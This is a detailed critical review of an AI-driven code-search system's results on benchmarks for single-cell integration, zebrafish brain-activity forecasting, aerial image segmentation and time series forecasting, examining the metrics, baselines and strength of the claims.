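The 40 winning methods also overlap. ERA added ComBat unprompted in the BBKNN winner and in some of the searches without advice. ComBat, BBKNN and the searches without advice are three of the 11 base methods, and 27 of the 55 pairs include at least one of them. If the parents were the versions that contain ComBat, about half of the recombinations had ComBat in at least one parent. The winners could therefore contain far fewer than 40 distinct ideas, and counting how many of them use ComBat would help to settle this.

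A method counted as a winner if it beat ComBat's own score. A program that runs ComBat on slightly better prepared data should score close to ComBat, and a tiny gain is enough to win. This fits Referee 9's remark in the *Peer Review File* that most of the gains were minimal. Repeated runs varied by around 5%, so some of the narrower winners might lose to ComBat if someone repeated their searches.

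Aygün and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the programs are diverse. They used a Gemini model to convert each program's code into a list of 3,072 numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content. They then measured how similar the lists were for each pair of programs, on a scale where 1 means that the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Pairs from repeat searches for the same method averaged 0.95, and other pairs averaged 0.91. For comparison, pairs of one single-cell program and one time series program averaged 0.74.

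The first submission used a t-test to show that the gap between 0.95 and 0.91 was statistically significant. Referee 1 objected that these similarity values violate the test's assumptions and asked for a picture instead. The team added a two-dimensional map on which the programs form two large clusters. One contains the deep-learning programs, which train neural networks with many layers, and the other contains the rest. Gemini's classification of the code confirmed the division.

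The map shows that ERA wrote more than one kind of program. But the split between deep learning and other methods is the most obvious one in the field, and the prompts for methods such as scVI already specified deep learning. The analysis also compares ERA's programs only with one another, so it would have to include the code of published methods to measure novelty.

The team never answered Referee 9's complaint that the best program only recombines known methods, but it defended recombination elsewhere. The paper introduces the technique as "similar to how scientists often combine ideas", and the team listed it among the main contributions in replies to two other referees. The team also wrote that recombined methods are in general "more performant than anything ever published". That claim is too strong, since 26 of the 55 recombined methods did not beat the leaderboard, which covers only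 a small fraction of the nearly 300 published tools.

The more modest argument, that methods usually advance by recombination, is persuasive. Several of the human methods in this comparison adapt earlier ones. scANVI modifies scVI, fastMNN is a faster version of mnnCorrect, and TabVI incorporates the transformer, a neural-network design best known from language models. If adding a known component to a known method means a program isn't novel, then these methods aren't novel either. The BBKNN winner should count as a new method by the field's usual standard. That doesn't mean all 40 winners are discoveries of the same kind, and the small gains Referee 9 noticed are a better reason for doubt than the use of old parts.

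### Letting the search choose its ideas

ERA keeps one research idea fixed throughout a search, so the team needed about 109 separate searches to try 87 methods. *Idea Search* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that changes ideas during a search. Its four authors, who all worked on the ERA paper too, tested it on batch integration.

They began with summaries of ten methods, the nine from the leaderboard and TabVI. A language model broke these into an "idea bank" of 30 short ideas, such as "Merge per batch nearest neighbor sets". In some experiments a model brainstormed 49 more, from standard techniques to quite exotic ones, such as placing the cells in hyperbolic space.

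At each step the search picks a program to revise, as ERA does, and one or more ideas from the bank to put in the prompt. After the new program has run, a model lists the ideas it contains and adds any new ones to the bank. An idea's score is the average score of all the programs that contain it. This is a crude way to assign credit, because a useless idea scores well if it often appears in the same programs as ComBat.

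Wang and colleagues compared two ways of picking ideas. One is random. The other is a bandit rule, named after slot machines, which favours options that have paid off but leaves some room for options with few trials. It gives each idea the value

idea value = 1 / rank + (α / number of ideas) × √(ln(1 + total uses) / (1 + uses of this idea))

where the idea with the highest average score has rank 1, and α sets the weight of exploration. The first term is 1 for the top idea and 0.5 for the second. The bonus is much smaller. With 30 ideas and 300 uses in total, an idea with a single use gets about 0.06 at the default setting of α = 1, and 0.23 at α = 4. Neither is enough to lift the second idea above the first. After an initial round in which every idea gets a turn, the top idea therefore stays on top until its average score falls.

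Each setting had five trials, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline was a tree search with no ideas in the prompt.

| Setting | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No ideas | 0.678 | 0.011 |
| Random choice, 30 expert ideas | 0.712 | 0.012 |
| Random choice, expanded bank | 0.698 | 0.018 |
| Bandit rule, 30 expert ideas | 0.692 | 0.007 |
| Bandit rule, expanded bank | 0.703 | 0.007 |

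The baseline typically stopped improving at around 300 nodes, while the searches with ideas reached higher scores. In the main comparison, both ways of choosing ideas averaged 0.697, which is 0.019 (about 3%) above the baseline. Wang and colleagues caution that this gain is about the size of the spread between trials. But an average of five trials varies less than a single trial, and the gain is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real.

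The differences between the settings are less certain. The brainstormed ideas seem to have helped the bandit rule and hurt random choice, perhaps because many of the ideas were poor and the bandit rule learned to avoid them. Raising α from 1 to 4 lowered the mean from 0.712 to 0.703. But the 0.712 seems to conflict with the table, where the bandit rule never averages more than 0.703, and it matches the figure for random choice with expert ideas. One of the two figures may be a mistake.

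The best program scored 0.728, against 0.694 for the best baseline program. The higher-scoring program came from random choice with a prompt that told the model to put the new ideas ahead of the existing code. However, the baseline had only five chances to produce an outlier, while the searches with ideas had five in each of several settings.

All these scores come from validation data rather than the six benchmark datasets, so they can't show whether any of the programs would beat ComBat or the BBKNN winner. The most useful baseline is also missing. ERA already gets better results when someone supplies an idea, so one search with a changing bank should be compared with a set of separate ERA searches that each use one fixed idea and together produce the same number of programs.

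## How well did ERA predict the activity of a zebrafish brain?

ERA's neuroscience task was to forecast the activity of 71,721 neurons in a zebrafish larva's brain over the next half minute. ERA produced two useful programs, one for the first time step and one for the rest. Together they had lower errors than every published model in the comparison, and each took under two hours to train. However, the team tested ERA only on the version of the task that gives a model very little past activity, and all the data come from one fish.

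### The recording

Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) introduced the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark in *ZAPBench*, using a two-hour recording of a six-day-old larva. Zebrafish larvae are transparent and are the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record activity across the whole brain while distinguishing individual neurons.

The fish's neurons contain an added protein that glows more brightly when calcium levels rise, as they do when a neuron fires. A microscope scanned the brain in 72 layers every 0.914 seconds, producing 7,879 three-dimensional images. Lueckmann and colleagues then used software to locate the neurons and averaged the brightness within each one. This gave each neuron an *activity trace*, a series of 7,879 values measured relative to the neuron's baseline brightness:

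activity = (brightness − baseline) / baseline

An activity of 0.2 therefore means 20% brighter than baseline.

The researchers paralysed the fish and recorded the nerve signals to its tail, which show when it is trying to swim. They used a projector below the fish to present nine conditions. In one, stripes drifted forward and the fish tried to swim along with them. In another, the whole scene switched between light and dark every 30 seconds. In the last, the projector showed nothing.

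Forecasting brain activity is a strict test of a model of the brain. Neuroscientists have built many such models, but it has been "relatively rare to be able to put them to the test", says Viren Jain, one of the project's leaders, in Google's *How we built one of the most ambitious datasets in brain activity*. Earlier benchmarks covered only a small part of a brain. The Sensorium competition's data, for example, include less than 0.1% of the neurons in a mouse's brain. Lueckmann and colleagues are also using an electron microscope to map the connections between neurons in the same fish, so researchers will eventually be able to check whether knowing these connections improves the forecasts.

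### The task and its score

The four time steps that a program received cover about 3.7 seconds, and the 32 steps it had to predict cover about 29 seconds. The score was the mean absolute error (MAE). For a forecast *h* steps ahead, this is

MAE(*h*) = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity|

over all neurons and all starting times. The search used the average over the 32 steps, and lower is better. For scale, the best earlier model had an MAE of about 0.027, so its typical miss was 2.7% of a neuron's baseline brightness.

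ZAPBench reserves one of the nine conditions for testing and splits each of the other eight into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. ERA trained its programs on the training data and used their errors on the validation data to guide its search, with the test data held out. The test periods are short, despite the huge number of neurons. For a ten-minute condition, 20% is two minutes, enough for only about four non-overlapping half-minute forecasts.

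ZAPBench also has a long-context setting, which gives a model 256 past steps, or almost four minutes of activity. Aygün and colleagues report results only for the short context. The two settings pose quite different problems because many stimuli repeat about every 64 steps. A 256-step input can cover roughly four repetitions, so a model can predict activity by continuing the pattern. In the short context, it has to infer what the fish is seeing and what will come next from only four steps, or a few seconds of activity.

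Lueckmann and colleagues found that long context improves forecasts, especially those further ahead, and that four of their five models performed about equally well with it. The team therefore had a good reason to choose short context, which makes differences between models easier to see. But a scientist who wanted the most accurate forecast would use long context, and ERA's programs may not be the best choice for that.

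### The models ERA had to beat

The competitors were five models and two simple rules, all of which Lueckmann and colleagues published with the benchmark in March 2025.

| Model | Input | Combines information from different neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Traces | No |
| TiDE | Traces and the upcoming stimulus | No |
| Time-Mix | Traces | No |
| TSMixer | Traces | Yes |
| U-Net | Video | Yes |

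The linear model predicts each of a neuron's 32 future values as a weighted sum of its four past values. It uses the same 4 × 32 = 128 fixed weights for every neuron. TiDE and Time-Mix are small neural networks that also handle each neuron separately. TSMixer alternates between combining time steps and combining neurons.

One of the simple rules predicts that each neuron will stay at its average activity over the past four steps. The other predicts the neuron's average response at that point in the stimulus cycle, regardless of recent activity. With short context and a forecast 32 steps ahead, only 53 of 120 model runs had a lower error than the second rule.

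TSMixer did not clearly outperform the models that treat neurons separately. Because neurons influence one another, Lueckmann and colleagues suspected that the trace-based models were missing useful information.

A U-Net is a neural network that shrinks an image in stages to capture large-scale patterns, then restores it to full size. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) adapted this design to three-dimensional video. The U-Net's error was about 8% lower than that of the best trace-based model when predicting one step ahead from a short context.

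Immer and colleagues then investigated where this advantage came from. The U-Net's error stayed at 0.0267 when they blanked out everything between the neurons, and also when they filled each neuron with a uniform brightness equal to the value in its trace. But the error rose to 0.0272 when they shuffled the traces among the neurons, so that each appeared in the wrong place. The U-Net was therefore using the arrangement of activity across cells, and the detail within each cell didn't matter. This suggests that a model without the video could do as well if it found another way to relate the neurons.

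In the same experiment, scrambling the layout of the whole brain raised the error by only 2%, so a small difference in MAE can reflect a real difference in what a model has learned.

Beating these models is a good result, but ERA had less competition here than in the single-cell task. The benchmark was only six months old when the ERA preprint appeared, so other groups had had little time to improve on the first baselines, which all came from one team. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann also worked on ERA's neuroscience task, so the ERA team knew the benchmark well.

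### ERA's general model

The first search produced a neural network that combines three kinds of information. Temporal convolutions, which are small filters that slide along the four input steps, detect patterns such as rising or falling activity. A learned "global brain state" summarizes activity across the brain, and the network uses this summary in every neuron's forecast. The network also learns an embedding for each neuron, which is a list of numbers that describes that neuron.

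The network passes these features through a series of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. A final layer then forecasts all the steps at once. This avoids a problem with some forecasting models, in which early mistakes can grow because each predicted step is used to predict the next.

Such a design might help when the context is short. Suppose one neuron responds to light and another is almost always quiet. In the dark, both have four values near zero, so a model given only those values must make the same forecast for both. The embeddings let the network distinguish the two neurons, and the brain state can indicate which stimulus the fish is seeing and therefore whether the light is likely to come on soon.

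Aygün and colleagues report that this model had a lower error than every baseline, including the U-Net and the stimulus rule, except when predicting one step ahead. They plot the errors but don't give a table of values or say how much lower the model's error was.

They also say that their models "effectively use cross-neuron information", which earlier trace-based models had struggled to do. This is plausible, since the brain state exists for that purpose. But the embeddings could explain part of the gain, because the linear model and Time-Mix apply identical rules to every neuron. The team doesn't report removing parts of the model one at a time, as it did for the winning single-cell program. Training the network once without the brain state and once without the embeddings would settle the question and take only a few hours.

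### A second model for one step ahead

The general model's weakness probably came from how the search scored programs. The score averaged the error over 32 steps, so the first step counted for only about 3% of the total. A program that became slightly worse at the first step and slightly better at the others would still have moved up the ranking. The U-Net also had its largest advantage over other models at the first step.

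The team therefore ran another search for a model specialised in one-step forecasts. The resulting model also summarises the whole brain, but it uses attention, which takes a weighted average and recalculates the weights for each input. Different parts of the brain can then contribute most to the summary at different moments.

The model then uses the summary to adjust each neuron's features, in a way that resembles a known technique called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM):

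adjusted feature = *γ* × feature + *β*

The network calculates *γ* and *β* from the summary. The closer *γ* is to 0, the less effect the original feature has. The same recent activity in a neuron can therefore lead to different forecasts depending on what the rest of the brain is doing. The U-Net also contains FiLM layers, but uses them to set how many steps ahead to predict.

This second model had the lowest error at one step ahead. The comparison is a little unfair to the U-Net because a single U-Net has to predict all 32 steps. Immer and colleagues chose the step at random for each training example, so only about one example in 32 was for the first step. A U-Net trained only on that step might do better than the published one.

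### The cost of training

Each of ERA's two forecasting models trains in under two hours on one T4, an older and fairly slow GPU (a processor used to train neural networks). The U-Net took 36 hours on 16 A100s, which are much faster GPUs. That is 576 GPU-hours, more than 288 times as many as either ERA model used.

Most of this saving comes from using traces instead of video. The traces contain about 565 million values, while the video contains about 1.5 trillion. According to Immer and colleagues, the earlier trace-based models also took only about two hours to train on a single A100. ERA's models therefore need little compute, as trace-based models usually do, but unlike the earlier ones, they beat the U-Net.

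These figures leave out the computing time spent developing the models. At more than three hours per candidate, a search of 180 programs would use as many GPU-hours as training the U-Net once, though on slower GPUs. Immer and colleagues used roughly 100,000 GPU-hours on the experiments in their paper.

### An attempt with simulated neurons

Neither forecasting model contains anything like a biological neuron. As a first step towards a model that does, the team told ERA to use Jaxley, a library for simulating neurons in biophysical detail. Jaxley is differentiable, meaning it can calculate how a small change in any parameter would change the output. This lets a program tune a simulation with the same methods that train neural networks.

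ERA's best Jaxley program simulates every neuron with the 1952 Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes as charged particles pass through the membrane's channels. The program treats each neuron as a single compartment, without branches, and adjusts the neuron's physical parameters according to its recent activity.

The simulated neurons have no connections, because simulating the connections directly would take too much computation. Instead, the program passes the neurons' outputs through an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a much shorter list of numbers and then expands that list. The program uses the expanded output as a correction to its forecasts. If two groups of neurons tend to be active together, the autoencoder can learn the pattern and adjust the forecasts for both.

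Aygün and colleagues describe this as modelling a *functional* connectome rather than a map of physical connections. The distinction matters because two neurons that both respond to light will be active together even if no connection links them.

The Jaxley program performed about as well as the trace-based baselines but did not beat the U-Net, which is respectable for a model with so many constraints. Even the best score would have been weak evidence that its simulated neurons behave like real ones, because the autoencoder can compensate for errors in the simulation. The team doesn't report how well the simulation predicts without the autoencoder.

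The recording is also too slow to check the simulated voltages. Lueckmann and colleagues scanned the brain about once a second, while the fastest zebrafish neurons can fire around a hundred times in that time. Very different firing patterns could produce nearly the same trace. The wiring map may help more than a better score would, because Google Research (2026) reports that ERA recovered the true mechanisms of a simulated zebrafish when given the wiring diagram.

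### What a low error means with one fish

A model can get a low MAE without predicting the events that a neuroscientist cares about. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 three-quarters of the time and 0.4 the rest of the time, with no warning of when it will change. Always predicting 0 gives the lowest possible MAE, 0.1, while always predicting the neuron's average activity, 0.1, gives an MAE of 0.15. An uncertain model can therefore lower its MAE by predicting that a mostly quiet neuron will stay quiet.

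Immer and colleagues also measured the correlation between predicted and recorded activity over each 32-step forecast, where 1 is a perfect match. With short context, the U-Net averaged 0.15 and the best trace-based model averaged 0.12. So even the best model in the original benchmark was poor at predicting when a neuron's activity would rise and fall. The ERA team scored its models only on MAE, so it is unclear whether their correlations are any higher.

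Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because brain activity is partly random, but nobody knows how much. The video also has flickering stripes about as wide as a neuron, which Lueckmann and colleagues could not remove without risking damage to the real signal. They expect the stripes to have little effect on the traces. But the differences between models are also small, and a model that combines data from many neurons might gain a little by predicting the noise they share.

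How well ERA's models would work on other fish is also unknown. Zebrafish brains differ in their details, and Lueckmann and colleagues expect any model trained on this recording to do worse on another animal. When Immer and colleagues trained the U-Net on up to eight other fish before this one, the error rose slightly, from 0.0257 to 0.0259. About 14% more data from the same fish lowered it to 0.0253.

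ERA's general model depends even more directly on this fish, because it learns a profile for each of the fish's neurons. Those profiles would be meaningless for another animal, so a laboratory would have to retrain the model on its own recording. Retraining would take only a couple of hours and would fairly test whether the design itself is good. The error bars in Aygün and colleagues' comparison don't show this, because they cover only the variation between three training runs on the same data.

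A quicker check would be to run ERA's best programs on the condition that ZAPBench reserves for testing, in which the left and right halves of the fish's view turn light or dark independently. This never happens in the training data. TiDE did badly on this condition because it relied on information about the stimulus. The U-Net kept its lead when predicting one step ahead but lost it when predicting further ahead. Aygün and colleagues report no results for ERA on this condition, but the recording and ERA's best programs are public, so anyone could run the test.

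## How strong is the satellite image result?

The satellite comparison is looser than the zebrafish one, in which all the models forecast the same stretches of the same recording. Here, ERA's scores are compared with results from five separate papers. ERA's three best programs scored between 0.80 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect, and the highest score in those papers was 0.762. The programs are good, but their lead probably comes from applying standard techniques thoroughly rather than from anything new.

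### The photographs and their labels

The task is *semantic segmentation*, which means labeling every pixel in an image rather than the image as a whole. In a satellite image of a parking lot, for example, the program has to label each pixel as car, pavement or tree. Researchers use the labeled images to monitor land use and respond to natural disasters.

ERA worked on the dense labeling remote sensing dataset (DLRSD), which adds pixel labels to an older collection called UC Merced. *Towards Better Exploiting Convolutional Neural Networks for Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2016) describes that collection as 2,100 aerial images, each 256 pixels square, from a US Geological Survey map. The images show 21 kinds of place, such as harbours, golf courses and mobile home parks, with 100 images of each.

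The "satellite" images in this task are aerial photographs. Each pixel covers 0.3 metres of ground, according to *Collaboratively boosting data-driven deep learning and knowledge-guided ontological reasoning for semantic segmentation* (2020), so each photograph shows an area about 77 metres wide. Images from the Landsat satellites, which are commonly used to map deforestation, have 30-metre pixels, so a whole DLRSD photograph would be less than three Landsat pixels wide. A high score on DLRSD is therefore weak evidence that a program would help with the deforestation research that one ERA team member does.

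The 17 labels are airplane, bare soil, building, car, chaparral, dock, field, grass, mobile home, pavement, sand, sea, ship, tank, tennis court, tree and water. Some, such as sea and water, are hard to tell apart. In the 2020 paper, researchers merged similar labels until eight were left, and removed every photograph that contained a field or a tennis court.

### How the score works

Aygün and colleagues scored the programs by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each label, the intersection is the number of pixels that have the label in both the program's map and the correct one. The union is the number that have it in at least one of the two maps.

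IoU = intersection / union

The mIoU is the average of this ratio over all the labels.

Suppose a photograph has 10 car pixels and 90 pavement pixels. A program finds six of the car pixels and also marks two pavement pixels as car. For the car label, the intersection is 6 and the union is 12, which counts the 10 real car pixels and the two wrongly marked ones. For pavement, the intersection is 88 and the union is 94, which counts the 90 real pavement pixels and the four car pixels it missed. The table compares this program with one that labels every pixel as pavement.

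| Program | Car IoU | Pavement IoU | mIoU | Correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds some of the car | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 94% |
| Labels everything pavement | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 90% |

The lazy program labels nearly as many pixels correctly, but its mIoU is much lower because cars make up half of the score but cover a tenth of the picture.

On DLRSD, each label counts for 1/17 of the score, or about 0.059, however rare it is. ERA's best program scores 0.058 higher than the best published one. In principle, a program could gain that much by going from 0 to 1 on one label with no change on the other 16. Aygün and colleagues report only the average, so it is unclear whether ERA's programs are better on all labels or mainly on a few difficult ones.

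### The three programs

The team gave ERA a fixed random split of the photographs, with 80% (1,680) for training and 20% (420) for testing. The published competitors are RE-Net, FURSformer, SCGLU-Net, MA-UNet and W13 Net, all neural networks designed for images taken from above.

| Program | Year | Design | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, Solution 2 | 2025 | SegFormer | 0.82 |
| ERA, Solution 1 | 2025 | U-Net++ | 0.81 |
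| ERA, Solution 3 | 2025 | U-Net | 0.80 |
| RE-Net | 2021 | Convolutional network | 0.762 |
| FURSformer | 2023 | Convolutional network and transformer | 0.753 |
| SCGLU-Net | 2024 | Convolutional network with attention | 0.666 |
| MA-UNet | 2022 | U-Net with attention | 0.619 |
| W13 Net | 2025 | Lightweight convolutional network | 0.580 |

Solution 3 is a U-Net, the same general design as the video model in the zebrafish task. The first half of the network, the *encoder*, shrinks the image, and the second half restores it to full size. Direct links carry fine detail from the encoder to the second half so that the final map has sharp edges. Solution 1 is a U-Net++, which adds layers along those links.

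Both programs use encoders that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, mostly of everyday objects. This *pretraining* helps because 1,680 photographs are very few for training a large network. An encoder that already recognises edges, textures and shapes only has to learn how they correspond to the 17 labels.

Solution 2 uses SegFormer, a transformer that directly relates distant parts of an image to one another. It got the highest score with the second smallest of SegFormer's six standard encoders. But the scores of ERA's three programs are so close that their order may be due to chance.

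All three programs also use *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the photographs. A program might flip a photograph, rotate it or change its colours, and it flips or rotates the correct map in the same way. The added variety makes individual photographs harder to memorise. Flips and rotations suit aerial images particularly well because a view from directly above has no right way up.

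*Test-time augmentation* applies the same technique after training. The program makes several flipped or rotated copies of a new photograph, predicts a map for each, returns the maps to the original orientation and averages them. Suppose that on the original photograph, the network gives a pixel a 0.45 probability of being car and 0.55 of being pavement. On three altered copies, the probability of car is 0.60, 0.55 and 0.64. The average of the four is 0.56, so the program labels the pixel as car instead of pavement.

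Averaging helps because the network makes slightly different mistakes on each copy, and these partly cancel. The benefit depends on how different the mistakes are. If the errors on *k* copies each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / *k*)

With eight copies and uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0), the typical error falls by 65%. But the copies are all of the same scene and go through the same network, so their errors are probably correlated. At ρ = 0.8, the typical error falls by only 9%.

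### Which changes raised the score

The table shows the main changes that Aygün and colleagues mark on the satellite search for Solution 3. The score in that search rose early and then nearly levelled off.

| Node | Change | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Combined two standard measures of training error | 0.704 |
| 49 | Stronger encoder (EfficientNet-B4) | 0.756 |
| 77 | More varied data augmentation | 0.769 |
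| 88 | Different encoder (SE-ResNeXt50) | 0.778 |
| 102 | Longer training and other training settings | 0.793 |
| 130 | Test-time augmentation | 0.794 |
| 549 | Larger encoder (ResNeXt101) | 0.811 |

A rewrite can change several things at once, so these steps don't isolate the effect of each technique. Still, test-time augmentation raised the record by only 0.001 when it first appeared, while the encoder changes and better training raised it by much more.

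The search passed FURSformer's published score at node 49, which used the stronger encoder, and passed RE-Net's at node 77. A competent engineer with a standard segmentation library could probably have done the same. Aygün and colleagues say that all three programs "build upon existing models, libraries and strategies". The phrase "novel solutions", which Dorfman and Brenner used for ERA's programs when they announced the preprint, doesn't fit this task.

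Combining known parts well is still useful, as it was in the single-cell task. ERA reached similar scores with three different designs, which suggests that its success did not depend on one lucky choice. A laboratory that has its own labelled photographs but no computer vision specialist could benefit a lot from that.

### Are the published scores comparable?

Aygün and colleagues list each competitor's year, design and score, but not which photographs its developers used for testing, how many labels they kept or whether they pretrained the network. Any of these choices could change the score.

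Researchers may not all use the same test photographs. *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) notes that a version of UC Merced with 17 labels for whole images has no official split into training and test data. The split matters more than the 420 test photographs might suggest, because a random fifth of the collection contains only about 20 of its 100 airplane scenes. If several of those are unusually difficult, the airplane score falls, and it counts as much as the score for pavement.

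Other studies have used DLRSD in quite different ways. Desai and Ghose (2021), in *Active Learning for Improved Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation in Satellite Images*, also had 1,680 training photographs but aimed to use pixel labels for as few as 34 of them. *Self-guided Few-shot Semantic Segmentation for Remote Sensing Imagery* (2023) divided the 17 labels into four groups for its tests. The 2020 paper merged labels, which makes the task easier because confusing sea with water is no longer a mistake. None of these three papers is among ERA's five competitors, but they show that a DLRSD score means little without the details of the test.

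The competitors' scores are also in an odd order, with the highest score in the oldest of the five papers and the lowest in the newest. If researchers were all competing on the same test, it would be strange to publish a 2025 network that scored 0.18 below one from 2021. More likely, the tests differed or the papers had other aims.

Their designs support the second explanation. W13 Net was meant to be lightweight, and small networks usually give up some accuracy. *FURSformer* introduces a way to combine local information from a convolutional network with global information from a transformer. *Region-Enhancing Network for Semantic Segmentation of Remote-Sensing Imagery*, the paper behind RE-Net, proposes a module that uses the context of each region, and tests it on DLRSD and a second dataset. A researcher who wants to show that a new component works doesn't need the largest encoder or eight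 flipped copies of each photograph. ERA, by contrast, tried about a thousand programs in the search for Solution 3 alone, with a high score as the only goal.

This weakens the claim by Dorfman and Brenner that ERA reached "expert-level performance" on every benchmark. ERA probably did as well as a specialist would with standard tools, but the comparison doesn't include a specialist who was trying to get the highest score. A fairer test would be to train RE-Net and FURSformer on ERA's 1,680 photographs, with similar pretraining and augmentation, and score them on the same 420. It should also include a SegFormer with default settings, to show how much the search added.

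### Did the test photographs guide the search?

The 420 test photographs also may not have been truly held out. In the zebrafish and single-cell tasks, data separate from the test set guided the search, but for DLRSD Aygün and colleagues name only a training set and a test set. They checked performance on the test set "for each experiment", which could mean once per search or once for every program in the search.

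The published search for Solution 3 reached 0.815, but the final results list it at 0.80. This is one clue that the search used different photographs from the final test. The two scores should match if they came from the same program and the same photographs, unless the team trained the program again before the final test. Google Research has published the programs that ERA generated, but settling the question would require the scoring code, which determines which photographs the search used.

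Even if the test photographs did guide the search, lucky selection probably explains only a small part of ERA's lead over RE-Net. Most of the working programs in the last few hundred nodes scored between 0.80 and 0.815, so the winner was only about 0.01 ahead of a typical late program, while the lead over RE-Net is between 0.04 and 0.06. The search had also passed RE-Net's score by node 77, before it had much opportunity to adapt to the quirks of a particular set of photographs.

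## Did ERA beat the best time series forecasters?

ERA's programs outscored every entry on the 18 May 2025 leaderboard of GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for forecasting time series. Their lead over the best published model was only about 1%, and ERA needed a separate program for each task. When ERA wrote one library for all the tasks, four published models outscored it. Newer forecasters have since moved to the top of the leaderboard, and during peer review the team withdrew its claim that the result was state of the art.

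### The benchmark and its score

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales. Forecasters traditionally fit a model to the series they want to predict. Recently, several companies have pretrained foundation models on huge collections of series, so that the models can forecast series outside their training data. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests both kinds of model on the same data.

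The data come from seven domains: economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud computing. Aksu and colleagues count 23 datasets, while the workshop version of *GIFT-Eval* has 28, the number the ERA team uses. Both versions have about 144,000 series, so the difference is probably only in how the datasets were counted.

The benchmark turns these datasets into 97 tasks, each a combination of a dataset, a time between readings and a forecast length. Many datasets appear three times, with short, medium and long forecasts. For readings taken every ten seconds, the three forecasts cover 10, 100 and 150 minutes. For yearly data, the forecast covers six years.

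The last 10% of each dataset is for testing, and the stretch just before it is for validation. ERA's searches scored programs on the validation data, and the team ran the finished programs on the test data. This comparison is better controlled than the satellite one because the benchmark fixes the test data for everyone.

The score starts from a very simple rule, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle. For daily sales with a weekly pattern, it predicts that next Saturday will be the same as last Saturday. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's average error by the average error of this rule on the training data:

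MASE = average |forecast − actual value| / average error of the seasonal naive rule in training

The division puts a series with values in the millions and a series with values in single digits on the same scale. GIFT-Eval then divides the model's MASE on each task by the seasonal naive rule's MASE on the test data. A score of 1 means the model is only as accurate as the rule, and lower is better.

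The overall score is the geometric mean of the 97 normalised scores, which is the 97th root of their product. If a model halves the seasonal naive rule's error on one task and doubles it on another, the two results cancel, because the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1. An ordinary average would be 1.25. An overall score of 0.734 means about 27% less error than the rule, averaged geometrically.

### A separate program for each task

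In the first experiment, the team ran a search of 300 nodes for each of 92 tasks, or 27,600 programs in total. The programs could use standard statistics and machine-learning libraries. The five largest tasks needed too much computation, so the team skipped them and used the naive baseline's score instead.

Aygün and colleagues publish the full leaderboard from 18 May 2025, with ERA's two results added to the 30 existing entries. These are the top six and three others for comparison:

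| Rank | Model | Type | Normalised MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ERA, one program per task | Search | 0.671 |
| 2 | TTM-R2, fine-tuned | Foundation model with further training | 0.679 |
| 3 | TimesFM 2.0 | Foundation model | 0.680 |
| 4 | TabPFN-TS | Foundation model | 0.692 |
| 5 | Chronos-Bolt (base) | Foundation model | 0.725 |
| 6 | ERA, one library | Search | 0.734 |
| 8 | PatchTST | Neural network without pretraining | 0.762 |
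| 21 | Auto-ARIMA | Classical statistics | 0.964 |
| 26 | Seasonal naive | Simple rule | 1.000 |

ERA came first even though it skipped five of the 97 tasks. If each skipped task was given the seasonal naive score of 1, ERA averaged about 0.657 on the other 92.

Still, a handful of tasks could account for ERA's small lead over TTM-R2. If the two had tied on 92 of the 97 tasks, ERA would have needed about 20% less error on the other five to get the same lead. The team published only one score for this experiment, so it is unclear whether a second set of searches would also have come first.

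ERA and the foundation models each had an advantage in this comparison. ERA had 300 attempts at each task, with feedback from that task's validation data, whereas most of the foundation models forecast without any training on the dataset. But some foundation models may have been trained on the test data originally. TTM-R2 is the fairest comparison because its developers also trained it further on the benchmark's data. In practice, foundation models can forecast a new dataset immediately, while ERA has to run a new search.

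The winning programs mostly used familiar methods. Many relied on gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Others averaged several models or split a time series into parts and forecast each part separately. ERA's contribution was to choose and adjust a method for each of the 92 tasks, which would be tedious to do by hand.

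### One library for every task

In the second experiment, the team asked ERA to write one forecasting library for all 97 tasks, using only basic Python packages for arithmetic, data tables and holiday dates. The library therefore contains no neural network or ready-made forecasting model.

It forecasts a series by explaining one part of it at a time. Each step works on the residuals, which are whatever the earlier steps have left unexplained, and the final forecast is the sum of the parts. Aygün and colleagues describe six steps:

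1. **Cleaning.** The library fills missing values with the median. It can also take logarithms, which turn steady percentage growth into a straight line.
2. **Base level.** It sets a starting level, such as the median of past values or the seasonal naive forecast.
3. **Trend.** It fits a line or curve to the residuals and extends it into the future. A damping factor flattens the trend gradually, so that a few good months do not turn into a forecast of endless growth.
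4. **Seasonality.** It averages the residuals at each point in the cycle, for example over all Mondays.
5. **Dates and holidays.** It finds the typical effect of features such as the month, the weekend or a public holiday.
6. **Recent errors.** It takes the median of the latest remaining errors and adds it to the forecast, with less weight on days further ahead.

A *configuration* specifies which steps to use and with what settings. The library has eight configurations. For each dataset, it tries them all on the validation data and uses the best one for the test. One configuration is just the seasonal naive forecast, a sensible fallback for series that are hard to predict. Another uses a trend but no holidays, and a third does the reverse.

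For an example that includes both, suppose a shop's median sales are 100 a day. The data end on a Wednesday, when the trend line is 10 above the median and rising by 2 a day. Saturdays usually add 20, public holidays take away 15, and recent sales have been 4 higher than all of this would predict. The task is to forecast sales three days ahead, on a Saturday that is also a public holiday.

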